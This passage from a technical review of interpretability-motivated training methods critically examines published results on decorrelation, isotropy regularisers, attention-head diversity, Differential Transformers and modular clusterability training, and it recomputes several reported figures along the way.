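to the loss. Here z holds the normalised activations of one feed-forward layer, I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. They applied this to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion. For comparison they also tried an L1 penalty, which penalises the total size of the activations and so encourages most of them to be near zero.

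GPT-3.5 judged whether each response met the criteria. The model had to continue a toxic prompt harmlessly in the toxicity test, give a positive view of a situation in the cognitive reframing test, and avoid simply agreeing with the user's stated beliefs in the sycophancy test.

| Model | Test | DPO | DPO with L1 | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
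| | Cognitive reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| | Cognitive reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| | Cognitive reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

Decorrelation beat plain DPO in all nine comparisons, which is the best evidence that it helps. The individual gains are less certain. The toxicity scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that the test used 100 prompts. If so, the two Llama 2 gains of 12 and 13 points are about 1.7 and 1.9 times their standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The Llama 3 differences would be only one or two prompts. Yan and colleagues write that L1 was worse in every setting, but it did slightly better on that test.

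Part of the toxicity gain may come from fewer refusals. A response passes only if it continues the text and is not toxic, so "sorry, I can't" counts as a failure, which is why the chat version of Llama 2 scored below the base version. On sycophancy, the Llama 2 base model scored 20.0 without worked examples or further training, so most of the apparent gain recovered performance lost during DPO.

The results also varied greatly with the layer chosen. Middle layers worked best for toxicity and very early layers for cognitive reframing. Plain DPO has no layer to choose, so choosing the layer by test score would favour the new method.

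The proposed explanation is that decorrelation reduces overfitting by making the model learn from more varied features. Yan and colleagues support this by showing larger reward margins on both training and evaluation data. The larger training margin is poor evidence, since they blame overfitting on an unlimited margin. The larger evaluation margin is more persuasive because the model was not trained on those examples.

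### Units or inputs?

Oskin's penalty compares units with one another, but Yan and colleagues' penalty may compare inputs. The product zzᵀ measures how similar activations are between inputs if each row of z holds the activations for one input, or between units if each row holds the activations of one unit.

Most of the evidence suggests that the penalty compares inputs rather than units. Yan and colleagues track decorrelation as one minus the cosine similarity between activations from different inputs, and describe the penalty as encouraging a larger margin between inputs. The penalty's weight of 0.0001 also fits this reading better. A feed-forward layer in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 11,008 units, or about 121 million pairs if each pair counts twice, as it does in the matrix. Even with an average squared correlation of only 0.01, a penalty over units would be about 120, far above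 the initial DPO loss of 0.69. With 16 inputs there are 240 pairs, counted the same way, and the penalty can't exceed 0.024 if the cosines are computed between single vectors. The formula shows no averaging over pairs, but if the code does average, this argument from the weight fails.

The two versions are mathematically closer than they look. For any matrix Z, the squared entries of ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same sum, and so do their diagonals. Therefore

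‖ZZᵀ − I‖² − ‖ZᵀZ − I‖² = number of rows − number of columns

and since the difference is constant, both penalties have the same gradient. In practice, what separates them is how the activations are scaled. Oskin standardises each unit, which gives true correlations between units. Scaling each input's vector to length 1 does not.

Cosine similarity depends heavily on the mean. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, point out that the average cosine between inputs is close to 1 when their mean is far from zero, whatever the shape of the data around that mean. For example, if two independent units each have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the average cosine is about 0.99 even though the units are uncorrelated. Now suppose two units are exact copies, both 1 on half the inputs and both −1 on the rest. The average cosine is 0, so they would count as completely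 decorrelated by this measure.

The penalty squares the cosines, so it would detect those copies, but the average that Yan and colleagues report would not. A rise in that average could simply mean that the mean activation moved closer to zero. Their experiments are reasonable evidence that making inputs less alike helped some Llama models with preference tuning, but they don't directly test the effect of decorrelating units.

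### Later work on specialised units

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, says it is unsettled whether to encourage or inhibit monosemanticity. Other work suggests that the answer depends on the data.

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary image features with two kinds of more monosemantic features. They obtained one kind by requiring a network's outputs to be non-negative during pretraining, and the other by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the original activations with only a few active units. They trained a simple classifier on each set of features after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones.

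| Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes | Correct labels | 90% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative features | 66.7% | 48.1% |

Monosemanticity made almost no difference with correct labels but helped by more than 11 points with very noisy ones. When fine-tuning on a tenth of the images, the gain was 3.9 points, and the monosemantic model had lower accuracy on its training images but higher accuracy on new ones. This would be expected if monosemantic features make it harder to memorise the quirks of a small or noisy dataset. Neither method uses a decorrelation penalty, so these results are evidence about monosemanticity, which decorrelation may produce, and not about the penalty itself.

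A network can also develop specialised units without any added pressure. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data in 25 clusters. A different input direction determined the answer in each cluster, and the training data did not identify the clusters. In a network of 4,096 GELU units, about 431 did nearly all the computation, and 78% of those had weights aligned with a single cluster. Of the aligned units, 46% also responded mainly to that cluster, compared with 72% when the network used SwiGLU, the gated activation function in Llama.

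Specialisation of this kind can reduce the amount of training data needed. A rival method that learns one set of important directions for the whole dataset did about as well as the networks when there were one or two clusters, but fell behind as the number of clusters grew. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that the number of examples such a method needs grows faster than any polynomial in the number of clusters, while a polynomial number is enough for a network. The experiment shows that reducing specialisation could hurt performance when different parts of the data follow different rules. It doesn't show that forcing extra specialisation would help, because they didn't compare networks with more and fewer specialised units.

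### Less isotropic representations did better

Rudman and Eickhoff built a regulariser that can increase or decrease isotropy, the degree to which a model's activations vary equally in all directions, and found that language models usually performed better with less of it. Many researchers had assumed that more isotropy would help, because language model activations tend to vary mostly along a few directions.

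Their measure starts from the covariance matrix of the token vectors from all layers. Its eigenvalues, e₁ to e_d, are the variances along d perpendicular directions. With some algebra, their score simplifies to

score = (PR − 1) / (d − 1), where PR = (sum of e)² / (sum of e²)

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many directions activity fills. Two equal variances give a PR of 2 and a score of 1, variances of 4 and 1 give a PR of 1.47 and a score of 0.47, and a single non-zero variance gives a score of 0. If all units have the same variance, reducing their correlations raises the score, so decorrelating the units also makes their activity more isotropic.

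The total loss is

task loss + λ × (1 − score)

A positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative one discourages it. Estimating the score from one training batch is unreliable, because a batch with fewer tokens than dimensions can't vary in every direction and so looks less isotropic than the data are. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore blend each batch's covariance matrix with one computed from 250,000 tokens and updated after every pass through the data. Without the blending, performance fell by as much as 6%.

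They fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine language tasks, using five random seeds for each setting. The best negative λ beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 model-task combinations, tied in one and did worse in five. The average gain was only about a third of a point, and the method had extra settings to tune. Better evidence comes from the trend across settings, where performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly in question answering, textual entailment and sentence similarity. ALBERT showed no clear trend on two tasks.

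An older regulariser, which lowers the average cosine similarity between tokens, moved the mean of the activations but left them extremely anisotropic. The three models fine-tuned with it had isotropy scores of 0.004 to 0.007, which corresponds to about four to six directions in a 768-dimensional layer. Earlier reports that this kind of regulariser helped are therefore not evidence that isotropy helps.

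Rudman and Eickhoff suggest that isotropy interferes with grouping inputs by class. To classify a review as positive or negative, a model benefits from placing positive reviews close together and far from negative ones. This creates large variance along the direction that separates the two groups, whereas an isotropic representation has equal variance in every direction.

More recently, *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found the opposite association when comparing how well monolingual and multilingual models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. More isotropic representations predicted better performance, after accounting for model size, layer depth, attention and how many tokens the word occupied. The study compared existing models, so some other difference between them could explain the result. Distinguishing many word senses may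 also need more directions than sorting reviews into two groups.

### Why anisotropy arises

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) trace anisotropy partly to the statistics of language, so removing it may do more harm than if it were just a defect of training. They followed the vectors for individual tokens through training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of common tokens stayed closer to their long-run average than the vectors of rare tokens did. The correlation between a token's log-frequency and its average distance from that long-run average was about −0.5. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in masked words and uses data more balanced across languages.

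They use geometry to connect this confinement to anisotropy. Suppose that related meanings lie on a curved surface within the much larger space of possible vectors. Very close to any point, a curved surface looks flat, as the ground does on Earth. If most training examples come from common words whose vectors stay near one point, the examples mostly cover a nearly flat part of the surface, which a few straight directions describe well. Curvature that would need additional directions then has little influence on training.

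Training then appears to strengthen those few directions. Bernas and colleagues estimated them from a model's activations and found that gradients along them were unusually large. These directions also accounted for more of the gradients' anisotropy than a control set with the same number of directions. Pushing toward isotropy therefore opposes the updates that training on prediction produces. This doesn't prove that anisotropy is useful, because the predominance of common words could also lead a model to neglect distinctions among rare ones.

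### Making attention heads disagree

Attention heads raise a similar question, since many can be removed from a trained model with little loss. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, tried to make them differ during training for translation. They tested three penalties, on similarity between the content the heads read, the positions they attend to and the outputs they produce. For outputs O₁ to O_H, the training objective includes

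disagreement = −(1/H²) × sum over all i and j of cos(O_i, O_j)

BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. From Chinese to English, applying the output penalty to the encoder, which processes the source sentence, raised the BLEU score from 24.13 to 24.78. The penalties on content and positions reached 24.64 and 24.42, and combining penalties brought no further gain. From English to German, applying the output penalty to all attention layers raised a small model's score from 27.64 to 28.51, close to the 28.58 of a larger model that trained at little more than half the speed.

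The improvement probably did not come from removing redundancy. Li and colleagues report the exponential of the disagreement, so the highest possible score is 1. The output score rose from 0.881 without the penalty to 0.997 with it, and they interpret the higher score as showing that the outputs are nearly perpendicular. But the formula also compares each head with itself, so eight perpendicular heads would have a disagreement of −8/64 and a score of 0.882. By that formula, the heads were already perpendicular on average before the penalty, although similar and opposed pairs could have offset each other. A score near 1 requires an average cosine of about −1/7 between different heads, which means that their outputs, scaled to equal length, add up to almost zero.

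The conclusion that nearly all heads attend to the same positions is also questionable. It relies on a score of 0.007, which corresponds to an overlap of about 5 summed over all the words in a sentence. In a 25-word sentence, that is 0.2 per word, where 1 would mean that every head puts all its attention on the same position.

In *Repulsive Attention*, An, Lyu and colleagues (2020) changed the training updates instead of adding a penalty. Each head's update averages the gradients of all the heads, giving more weight to heads with similar parameters, and includes a second term that pushes the head's parameters away from those of the other heads. On English-to-German translation, BLEU rose from 27.3 to 28.4, compared with 28.2 for the earlier disagreement penalty. Training steps took 18% longer than usual, compared with 35% longer for the penalty. Applying the method only to the first layer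 worked nearly as well as applying it to every layer.

An and colleagues found direct evidence of lower redundancy by removing heads one at a time from the trained translation models. In the ordinary model, most removals made little difference and some improved the results, whereas in the repulsive model more of the heads mattered. Yet diversity alone doesn't explain the gains. On one sentence-classification task, the version with the highest accuracy (84.76%) had less varied heads than a version with 84.58%. Sharing gradients between heads, or the random noise that the better version adds to its updates, may also have helped.

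### Differential Transformers

The Differential Transformer reduces redundancy among heads through its architecture, without penalising similarity. Each of its heads computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

attention = first weights − λ × second weights

where λ is learned. The subtraction cancels attention that both sets give to irrelevant words, much as a differential amplifier cancels noise common to two wires. It can also produce negative attention, so that a head subtracts a word's content instead of just ignoring it.

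Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a differential transformer and compared it with an ordinary one. The differential transformer's heads attended to more varied positions, produced less similar features and contributed more evenly to the result. The differential design uses fewer, wider heads, but giving an ordinary transformer fewer, wider heads did not have this effect.

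Kong and colleagues identify two other likely reasons for the model's good performance: negative attention makes the heads more expressive, and the learned λ makes training smoother. Holding λ fixed removed most of the gain in smoothness. Because the model combines these changes with lower redundancy, we can't tell from its performance how much the lower redundancy contributes.

They also added a similar operation to already trained models, subtracting a learned transformation from the outputs of selected heads. After training on 887 million tokens, the average score of Llama 3.2 3B on eleven tests rose from 60.2 to 64.2. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, reached 61.8 with the same data. The whole difference between the two methods comes from WSC, a test that asks what a pronoun refers to, on which the new method scored 63.5 and LoRA 36.5. These two scores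 add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always no. Without WSC, the new method averages 64.3 and LoRA 64.4.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods decorrelate different things. Oskin acted on units inside the feed-forward layers, whereas Rudman and Eickhoff regularised the token vectors that pass between layers. A model with uncorrelated units can still have an anisotropic residual stream, for instance if thousands of those units write along the same direction. Oskin's finding of roughly equal performance is therefore compatible with the performance losses from forced isotropy.

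Training stage probably matters too. A model that has finished pretraining relies on its dominant directions, and fine-tuning leaves it little time to reorganise. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that encouraging isotropy throughout pretraining might give a different result. Oskin's models had the penalty while they were forming their representations, so they could develop different representations that worked equally well.

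Decorrelation may help when training data is scarce or its labels are noisy, because constraining a model's features could stop it from relying on accidental patterns. This would fit the noisy-label results and the gains in preference tuning. It would also fit Oskin's experiment, where the model saw each text only once and so had less opportunity to memorise it, leaving the penalty little overfitting to prevent. But scarcity alone can't explain all the results, since encouraging isotropy hurt performance even on small fine-tuning datasets.

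The strength of the pressure differs just as much. In Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments, the isotropy term could add as much as 5 to a task loss that starts at about 0.7 for a choice between two answers. The penalty in preference tuning adds at most 0.024 if it compares 16 inputs. A weak term may act mainly as mild regularisation, while a strong one forces the model to give up useful structure. Oskin's penalty at strength 1 is an exception, because it removed nearly all correlation without obviously worsening prediction.

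The evidence that decorrelation improves task performance comes mostly from related interventions, and the one direct test in pretraining found roughly equal quality. For now, better task performance is a weak reason to decorrelate a language model's units. A fair test would apply each penalty from the start of pretraining, at several strengths and with multiple random seeds, then fine-tune the resulting models on both small and large datasets.

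## Training neurons into separate groups

Decorrelation acts on units' activations without directly constraining the connections between them. Another approach divides a layer's units into groups and penalises the weights that connect one group to another. If the groups hardly interact, a researcher could study each one alone, and an edit inside one group should have little effect on the rest. Training can produce weakly connected groups fairly easily, but giving each group its own function has proved much harder.

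### Measuring separation in a weight matrix

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measure separation by clusterability, the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside groups:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

Each group contains some of the layer's inputs and some of its outputs, and a weight lies inside a group if it connects an input and an output in that group. For example, in a layer with four inputs and four outputs, group 1 could contain inputs 1 and 2 and outputs 1 and 2, and group 2 could contain the rest.

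| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The squared weights inside group 1 are 9, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 15, and those inside group 2 also add up to 15. The four non-zero weights between the groups contribute 1 each, which brings the total to 34, so clusterability is 30/34, or about 0.88. If all sixteen weights had the same size, it would be 0.5. With k equal groups, the chance level is 1/k.

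Because the weights are squared, one large connection between groups lowers clusterability more than many small ones with the same total weight. Groups can therefore communicate a good deal through small weights and still score highly. In the example, halving the four weights between the groups cuts their contribution from 4 to 1 and raises clusterability to 0.97, but half of the original signal still passes between the groups.

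### Clusterability before language models

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* whether ordinary training already produces groups. They treated a network as a graph whose edge weights are the absolute values of the network's weights, and divided its units into groups using spectral clustering, a standard algorithm. For each group, they calculated the fraction of its members' total edge weight that connects to units outside the group. The sum of these fractions is the n-cut. In the example above, the fraction is 4/18, or 22%, for both groups, because each weight inside a group is counted twice, once for each unit it connects.

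Any set of uneven weights can be grouped to some extent, so the researchers compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, with dropout and with 90% of the weights pruned. When divided into four groups, all ten were more clusterable than all of their 320 shuffled copies. But the difference was small. On average, 46% of a group's edge weight led outside the group, compared with 51% after shuffling. With two groups, no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

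Filan and colleagues then trained for clusterability by penalising certain eigenvalues of the graph, which are small when a network is easy to split. In small pruned networks, the n-cut for twelve groups fell from 7.11 to 5.51. Test accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%, which they describe as a small loss, although it means the number of errors rose by more than 50%. Without pruning, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, but the regularised networks were less clusterable than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. The penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. Another method, which takes less computation, starts training with weaker connections between randomly chosen groups. It made fully connected networks more clusterable without reducing accuracy. Neither method made convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, clusterable.

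### Charging for the length of connections

Brain-inspired modular training doesn't fix the groups in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every unit a position in space, as neurons have in a brain, and charged for long connections:

cost = λ × sum over connections of (length × |weight|)

A connection's length is the distance between layers plus A times the sideways distance between the two units it joins. When A is 0, every connection has the same length and the penalty reduces to the ordinary L1 penalty, which only encourages small weights. When A is larger, placing units that work together close to each other lowers the penalty.

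Gradient descent has trouble moving a unit across a layer, because the unit would have to lose its useful connections on one side before growing new ones on the other. Every few hundred steps, the method therefore swaps pairs of units in the same layer, along with all their weights, where this would shorten the wiring. The swaps don't change the network's output.

On simple formulas, the resulting diagrams matched the structure of the formulas. When two outputs depended on separate inputs, the network split into two parallel parts. When three outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², one layer kept only three active units, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. The penalty on wiring therefore preserved sharing where it saved connections. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, though the error on one formula rose about elevenfold, from a very low level.

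Visible modules did not always have separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 split into three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module seems to supply part of the evidence for every answer, and the network adds it up. Liu and colleagues compare the result to majority voting, but in a majority vote the two remaining modules would usually still give the right answer.

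*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether this training makes circuits easier to find. The networks classified handwritten digits. An automated search looked for the units that detect closed loops (8 versus 3) or straight lines (4 versus 9) by copying activations from the run on one image into the run on another. The gap in the table is the difference between the circuit's output scores and the full network's, so a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit.

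| Training | Gap, loops | Gap, lines | Circuit sparsity, loops | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| L1 penalty alone | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

The L1 penalty alone accounts for 86% of the improvement on loops and 99% on lines, so most of the benefit comes from having fewer connections rather than from where they are. The search was only about 2% faster, but swapping increased training memory by about half. Nainani also warns that constraining a network this much might push unrelated features into the same units, leaving even a small circuit hard to interpret.

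### Clusterability as a training loss

Golechha and colleagues first confirmed that ordinary networks are only weakly separated into groups. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best division into two groups had a clusterability of about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. This may overstate the separation, because chance is 0.5 only if the groups are of equal size. If the algorithm had put 72% of the units in one group and 28% in the other, a matrix of identical weights would also have scored 0.6.

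They then added clusterability to the training objective:

loss = prediction loss − λ × sum of C over the chosen layers

Most experiments used four groups, with units assigned arbitrarily in consecutive blocks of equal size. Choosing the groups with a clustering algorithm gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training. This makes sense for hidden units because they have no fixed role at the start, so training can determine which computation goes in which block.

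The pressure to separate is strong compared with the prediction loss. Golechha and colleagues used a λ of 40 for their main results. At that value, moving one layer from chance to complete separation lowers the loss by 30, while a classifier that guesses among ten classes has a prediction loss of only 2.3. They found that their results changed little with other values of λ.

Clusterability is a ratio, so shrinking all of a network's weights doesn't improve it, but rescaling some of them can sometimes do so. If a ReLU unit (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) gets input only from its own group and sends output only to another group, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 makes its output ten times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels that increase, so the network's output doesn't change. The incoming weights, which are inside the group, now count for more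 in their layer's score, and the outgoing weights, which are between groups, count for a hundredth of what they did. Both layers become more clusterable even though the groups affect each other exactly as much as before. Nobody has reported how much this happens in training, but the possibility is a reason to check separation by ablation as well as from the weights.

### Smaller circuits in an image model

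The CIFAR-10 experiment gave the clearest benefits. Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that a given class did not need, one after another, and counted the parameters left. On average, the circuits in the ordinary model had 61% more parameters than those in the modular one.

It is unclear how much of this saving comes from grouping. In a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, four groups have 1,024 weights within them and 3,072 between them, and the loss pushes all 3,072 toward zero. The ordinary model was trained without this pressure, so it had many more large weights when pruning began. A fair control would be a network with the same number of small weights, placed at random. Nainani's comparison with the L1 penalty suggests that this control might achieve much of the same saving.

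Two ablation tests showed some specialisation by class. Switching off every group but one tests whether that group is sufficient for recognising a class, and switching off only that group tests whether it is necessary. One group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another was for recognising deer. A third mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest this is because things in all three classes have a pointed front, though a blue background would explain it equally well. They report that the modular model was over 95% accurate for every class. This figure probably refers to the training images, because a network with a single convolutional layer of 16 channels would normally do far worse on new photographs.

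A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 reached complete separation in every component and still solved the task. Its embeddings had nearly the same frequency patterns as those of ordinary transformers trained on this task, which suggests that grouping changed where the computation took place but not the algorithm the model learned.

### Language models

Fine-tuning quickly separated the weights of language models too. These are the scores for Pythia with 70 million parameters, before and after two passes through the fine-tuning data:

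| Groups | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Even at a score of 0.966, the groups are still connected. With four groups, there are three weights between groups for every weight within a group, and at this score a typical weight between groups is 11% of the size of one within a group. If the weights from other groups all push a unit in the same direction, together they contribute about a third as much as the weights from its own group.

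For their main test of function, Golechha and colleagues used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with and without the clusterability loss. They took predictions that the intact model got right, turned off all but one group of feed-forward units at a time, and recorded which predictions stayed correct. In the ordinary model, about 30% of these predictions failed whichever group was left on, compared with about 1% in the modular model.

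The paper gives two incompatible interpretations of this result. In the main text, the counts are the number of groups that a prediction needs, so a count of 1 means that it needs only one group. In an appendix, they are the number of groups that cannot make the prediction when every other group is turned off. A count of 1 would then mean that any of the other three groups could make the prediction on its own, which is redundancy and close to the opposite of specialisation. Attention and the token embeddings also stayed active throughout the test, so some predictions may have needed little from any group.

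The 2025 paper's conclusion changed as the evidence on language models grew. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) had already claimed interpretability gains from an earlier form of the loss, though Golechha withdrew it in July 2025. The first version of the 2025 paper still claimed such gains, because groups specialised and language models often needed only one of them. The third version includes a Gemma model trained on chemistry. Its groups did not specialise in different chemistry topics, and it performed worse than the ordinary model. The remaining claim is that modular training makes circuits smaller without making the groups specialise. This is a more modest benefit, and the 61% figure supporting it comes from an image model.

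School subjects may be particularly hard to separate. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examined 939,008 feed-forward units in three ordinary language models and calculated how concentrated each was on a single subject. None exceeded 60%, and 99% were below 39%. When the categories were languages and code instead of subjects, between 0.65% and 1.14% of units exceeded 60%. In Mistral 7B, removing 2,293 units tied to Chinese, or 0.5% of the total, raised the loss on Chinese text by 6.09 nats more than removing the same number of random units.

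Han and colleagues found that broad kinds of reasoning also separate without added pressure. They checked whether tasks shared units only because their prompts were worded alike, and concluded that this did not explain the four domains. Topics within chemistry share vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, so a model gains little by handling them with different units. A better test of modular training might use languages, which ordinary models already begin to handle with separate units.

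### Why separate wiring can leave functions mixed

The clusterability loss depends only on the weights and has no term for what a group computes. Suppose two groups both need the information that a text is about royalty. Sending it from one group to the other lowers clusterability, but giving each group its own royalty detector does not, so the loss encourages duplicates. Oskin's decorrelation penalty discourages duplicates within a layer and does not measure the connections between groups. Either method might leave a model with narrower connections, but a model trained for clusterability could be harder to edit if every group has its own copy of a fact.

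Even a small amount of communication between two groups of neurons can mix their functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 units, each of which received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half needed to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its digit was odd. They varied the number of connections between the halves and measured specialisation in three ways, one of which was to test how well each half could identify the other's digit.

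They expressed separation as Q, which runs from 0 to 0.5 for two equal groups. If a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves is present,

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of those connections remain, there was little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% remaining. If all the connections had equal weights, clusterability C would be 1/(1 + p) and Q would be C − 0.5, so the threshold of 0.49 corresponds to a clusterability of 0.99. Pythia reached 0.983 with two groups, just below that threshold. The comparison is rough, because Pythia's weights vary in size and its task is far more complicated, but it shows that a clusterability close to 1 can still be too low for specialisation.

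Béna and Goodman (2025) later found, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, that specialisation also requires a task with meaningfully separable parts and appears more readily when the network has few resources. Next-word prediction meets the first condition poorly. A quarter of GPT-2's feed-forward units may also be enough to make many easy predictions, so a group would have little need for the others.

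In a transformer, information can also pass between groups through the residual stream. GPT-2 small has a stream 768 numbers wide, so with four groups, each reads mainly from its own 192 coordinates. But each word's embedding spans all 768, so every group receives information about every word. When training separates only the input matrices of the feed-forward layers, as in the main GPT-2 run, a unit in group 1 can write to coordinates that group 2 reads in the next layer, and the score doesn't count this as a connection. Separating the output matrices as well would prevent this. The attention layers could still move information from any coordinate to any other, since Golechha and colleagues left the separation of attention heads in language models to future work. All the groups also contribute to the same final word scores.

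The stream also makes separation harder to achieve. In a simple network, training can reorder the units in each hidden layer independently. Liu and colleagues point out that residual connections remove this freedom, because every layer on the stream has to share one ordering. A coordinate useful to group 1 in an early layer and to group 3 in a late one can't change position between the two layers. They also had to remove layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the whole stream at once, to apply their method to a two-layer transformer.

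The right grouping may also depend on whether units are grouped by their inputs or their effects. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al., 2022) grouped units first by the information they receive and then by what they influence, and the two sets of groups had little in common. A clusterability loss that covers the weights on both sides of a layer requires the same grouping to fit both inputs and effects. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* accordingly measures the wiring and the specialisation of groups separately.

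Conversely, a network's functions can be separate even when its individual units are not. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for independent functions along combinations of units. In a recurrent network trained on eleven cognitive tasks, they compared two tasks that need different computations. They removed parts of the network and scored how well each removal harmed one task while sparing the other. Removing sets of single units scored 0.00. Removing sets of directions scored 0.37 after a rotation of the network's activity and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. In language models, including Pythia, they found largely separate directions for syntax and meaning, but they did so by testing which sentences looked similar along each set of directions, without removing anything.

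Clusterability can't detect independent functions that are spread across the same units. Suppose a linear layer triples one direction and leaves a second, perpendicular direction unchanged. If each direction corresponds to a single unit, the weights are 3 and 1 on the diagonal and clusterability is 1. Rotating the inputs and outputs by 45 degrees changes the weights to 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The layer still treats the two directions independently, but its clusterability is now 8/10. A low score for an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that its functions are entangled. Training for clusterability may partly align existing structure with the units rather than separating functions that were entangled, which would help researchers who study individual units.

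### Does grouping simplify what a layer can compute?

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that grouping makes networks much simpler. It starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. Crossing from one region to another switches some unit on or off, so counting the possible on-off patterns gives an upper limit on the number of regions. A layer of n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns. For a layer in separate groups of sizes n₁ to n_k, the paper replaces this with

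2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂) + … + 2^(n_k)

For 64 units in four groups of 16, that would reduce the limit from about 18 quintillion patterns to 262,144.

The counts should multiply. Two groups of two units have four patterns each, and since any pattern in the first can occur with any pattern in the second, the layer has 4 × 4 = 16 patterns. The paper's formula gives 4 + 4 = 8. A simple layer reaches all 16: give it four inputs and let each unit fire when its own input is positive. This layer has a clusterability of 1, and each combination of signs among the inputs produces a different pattern. In general,

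2^(n₁) × 2^(n₂) × … × 2^(n_k) = 2ⁿ

so grouping doesn't change the limit at all.

Grouping can reduce the number of regions when a layer has fewer inputs than units, but the reduction is much smaller than the paper's formula implies. Four units that take two inputs can divide the plane into as many as 11 regions. If two of the units take only the first input and the other two take only the second, each pair divides its own axis into 3 intervals. These counts still multiply, so the layer has 3 × 3 = 9 regions, 2 fewer than the maximum without grouping.

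The second part of the argument is about superposition, which is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n. Golechha and colleagues again add across groups, to get e^(n₁) + … + e^(n_k) instead of eⁿ, and conclude that grouping leaves exponentially fewer features to search through.

A layer's total capacity is the sum of its groups' capacities if every feature lies entirely within one group, because features in different groups are then exactly perpendicular and don't interfere. Separating the layer's weights doesn't guarantee this, because all the groups are active at once and the layer's output can still point in any direction in the full n-dimensional space, including directions that span several groups. If every later layer kept the same separation, no unit could read all of a feature that spans groups, and the sum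 would be a reasonable estimate. In the fine-tuned language models, however, attention reads across all the coordinates of the residual stream, so these features remain usable.

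## Training with most connections removed

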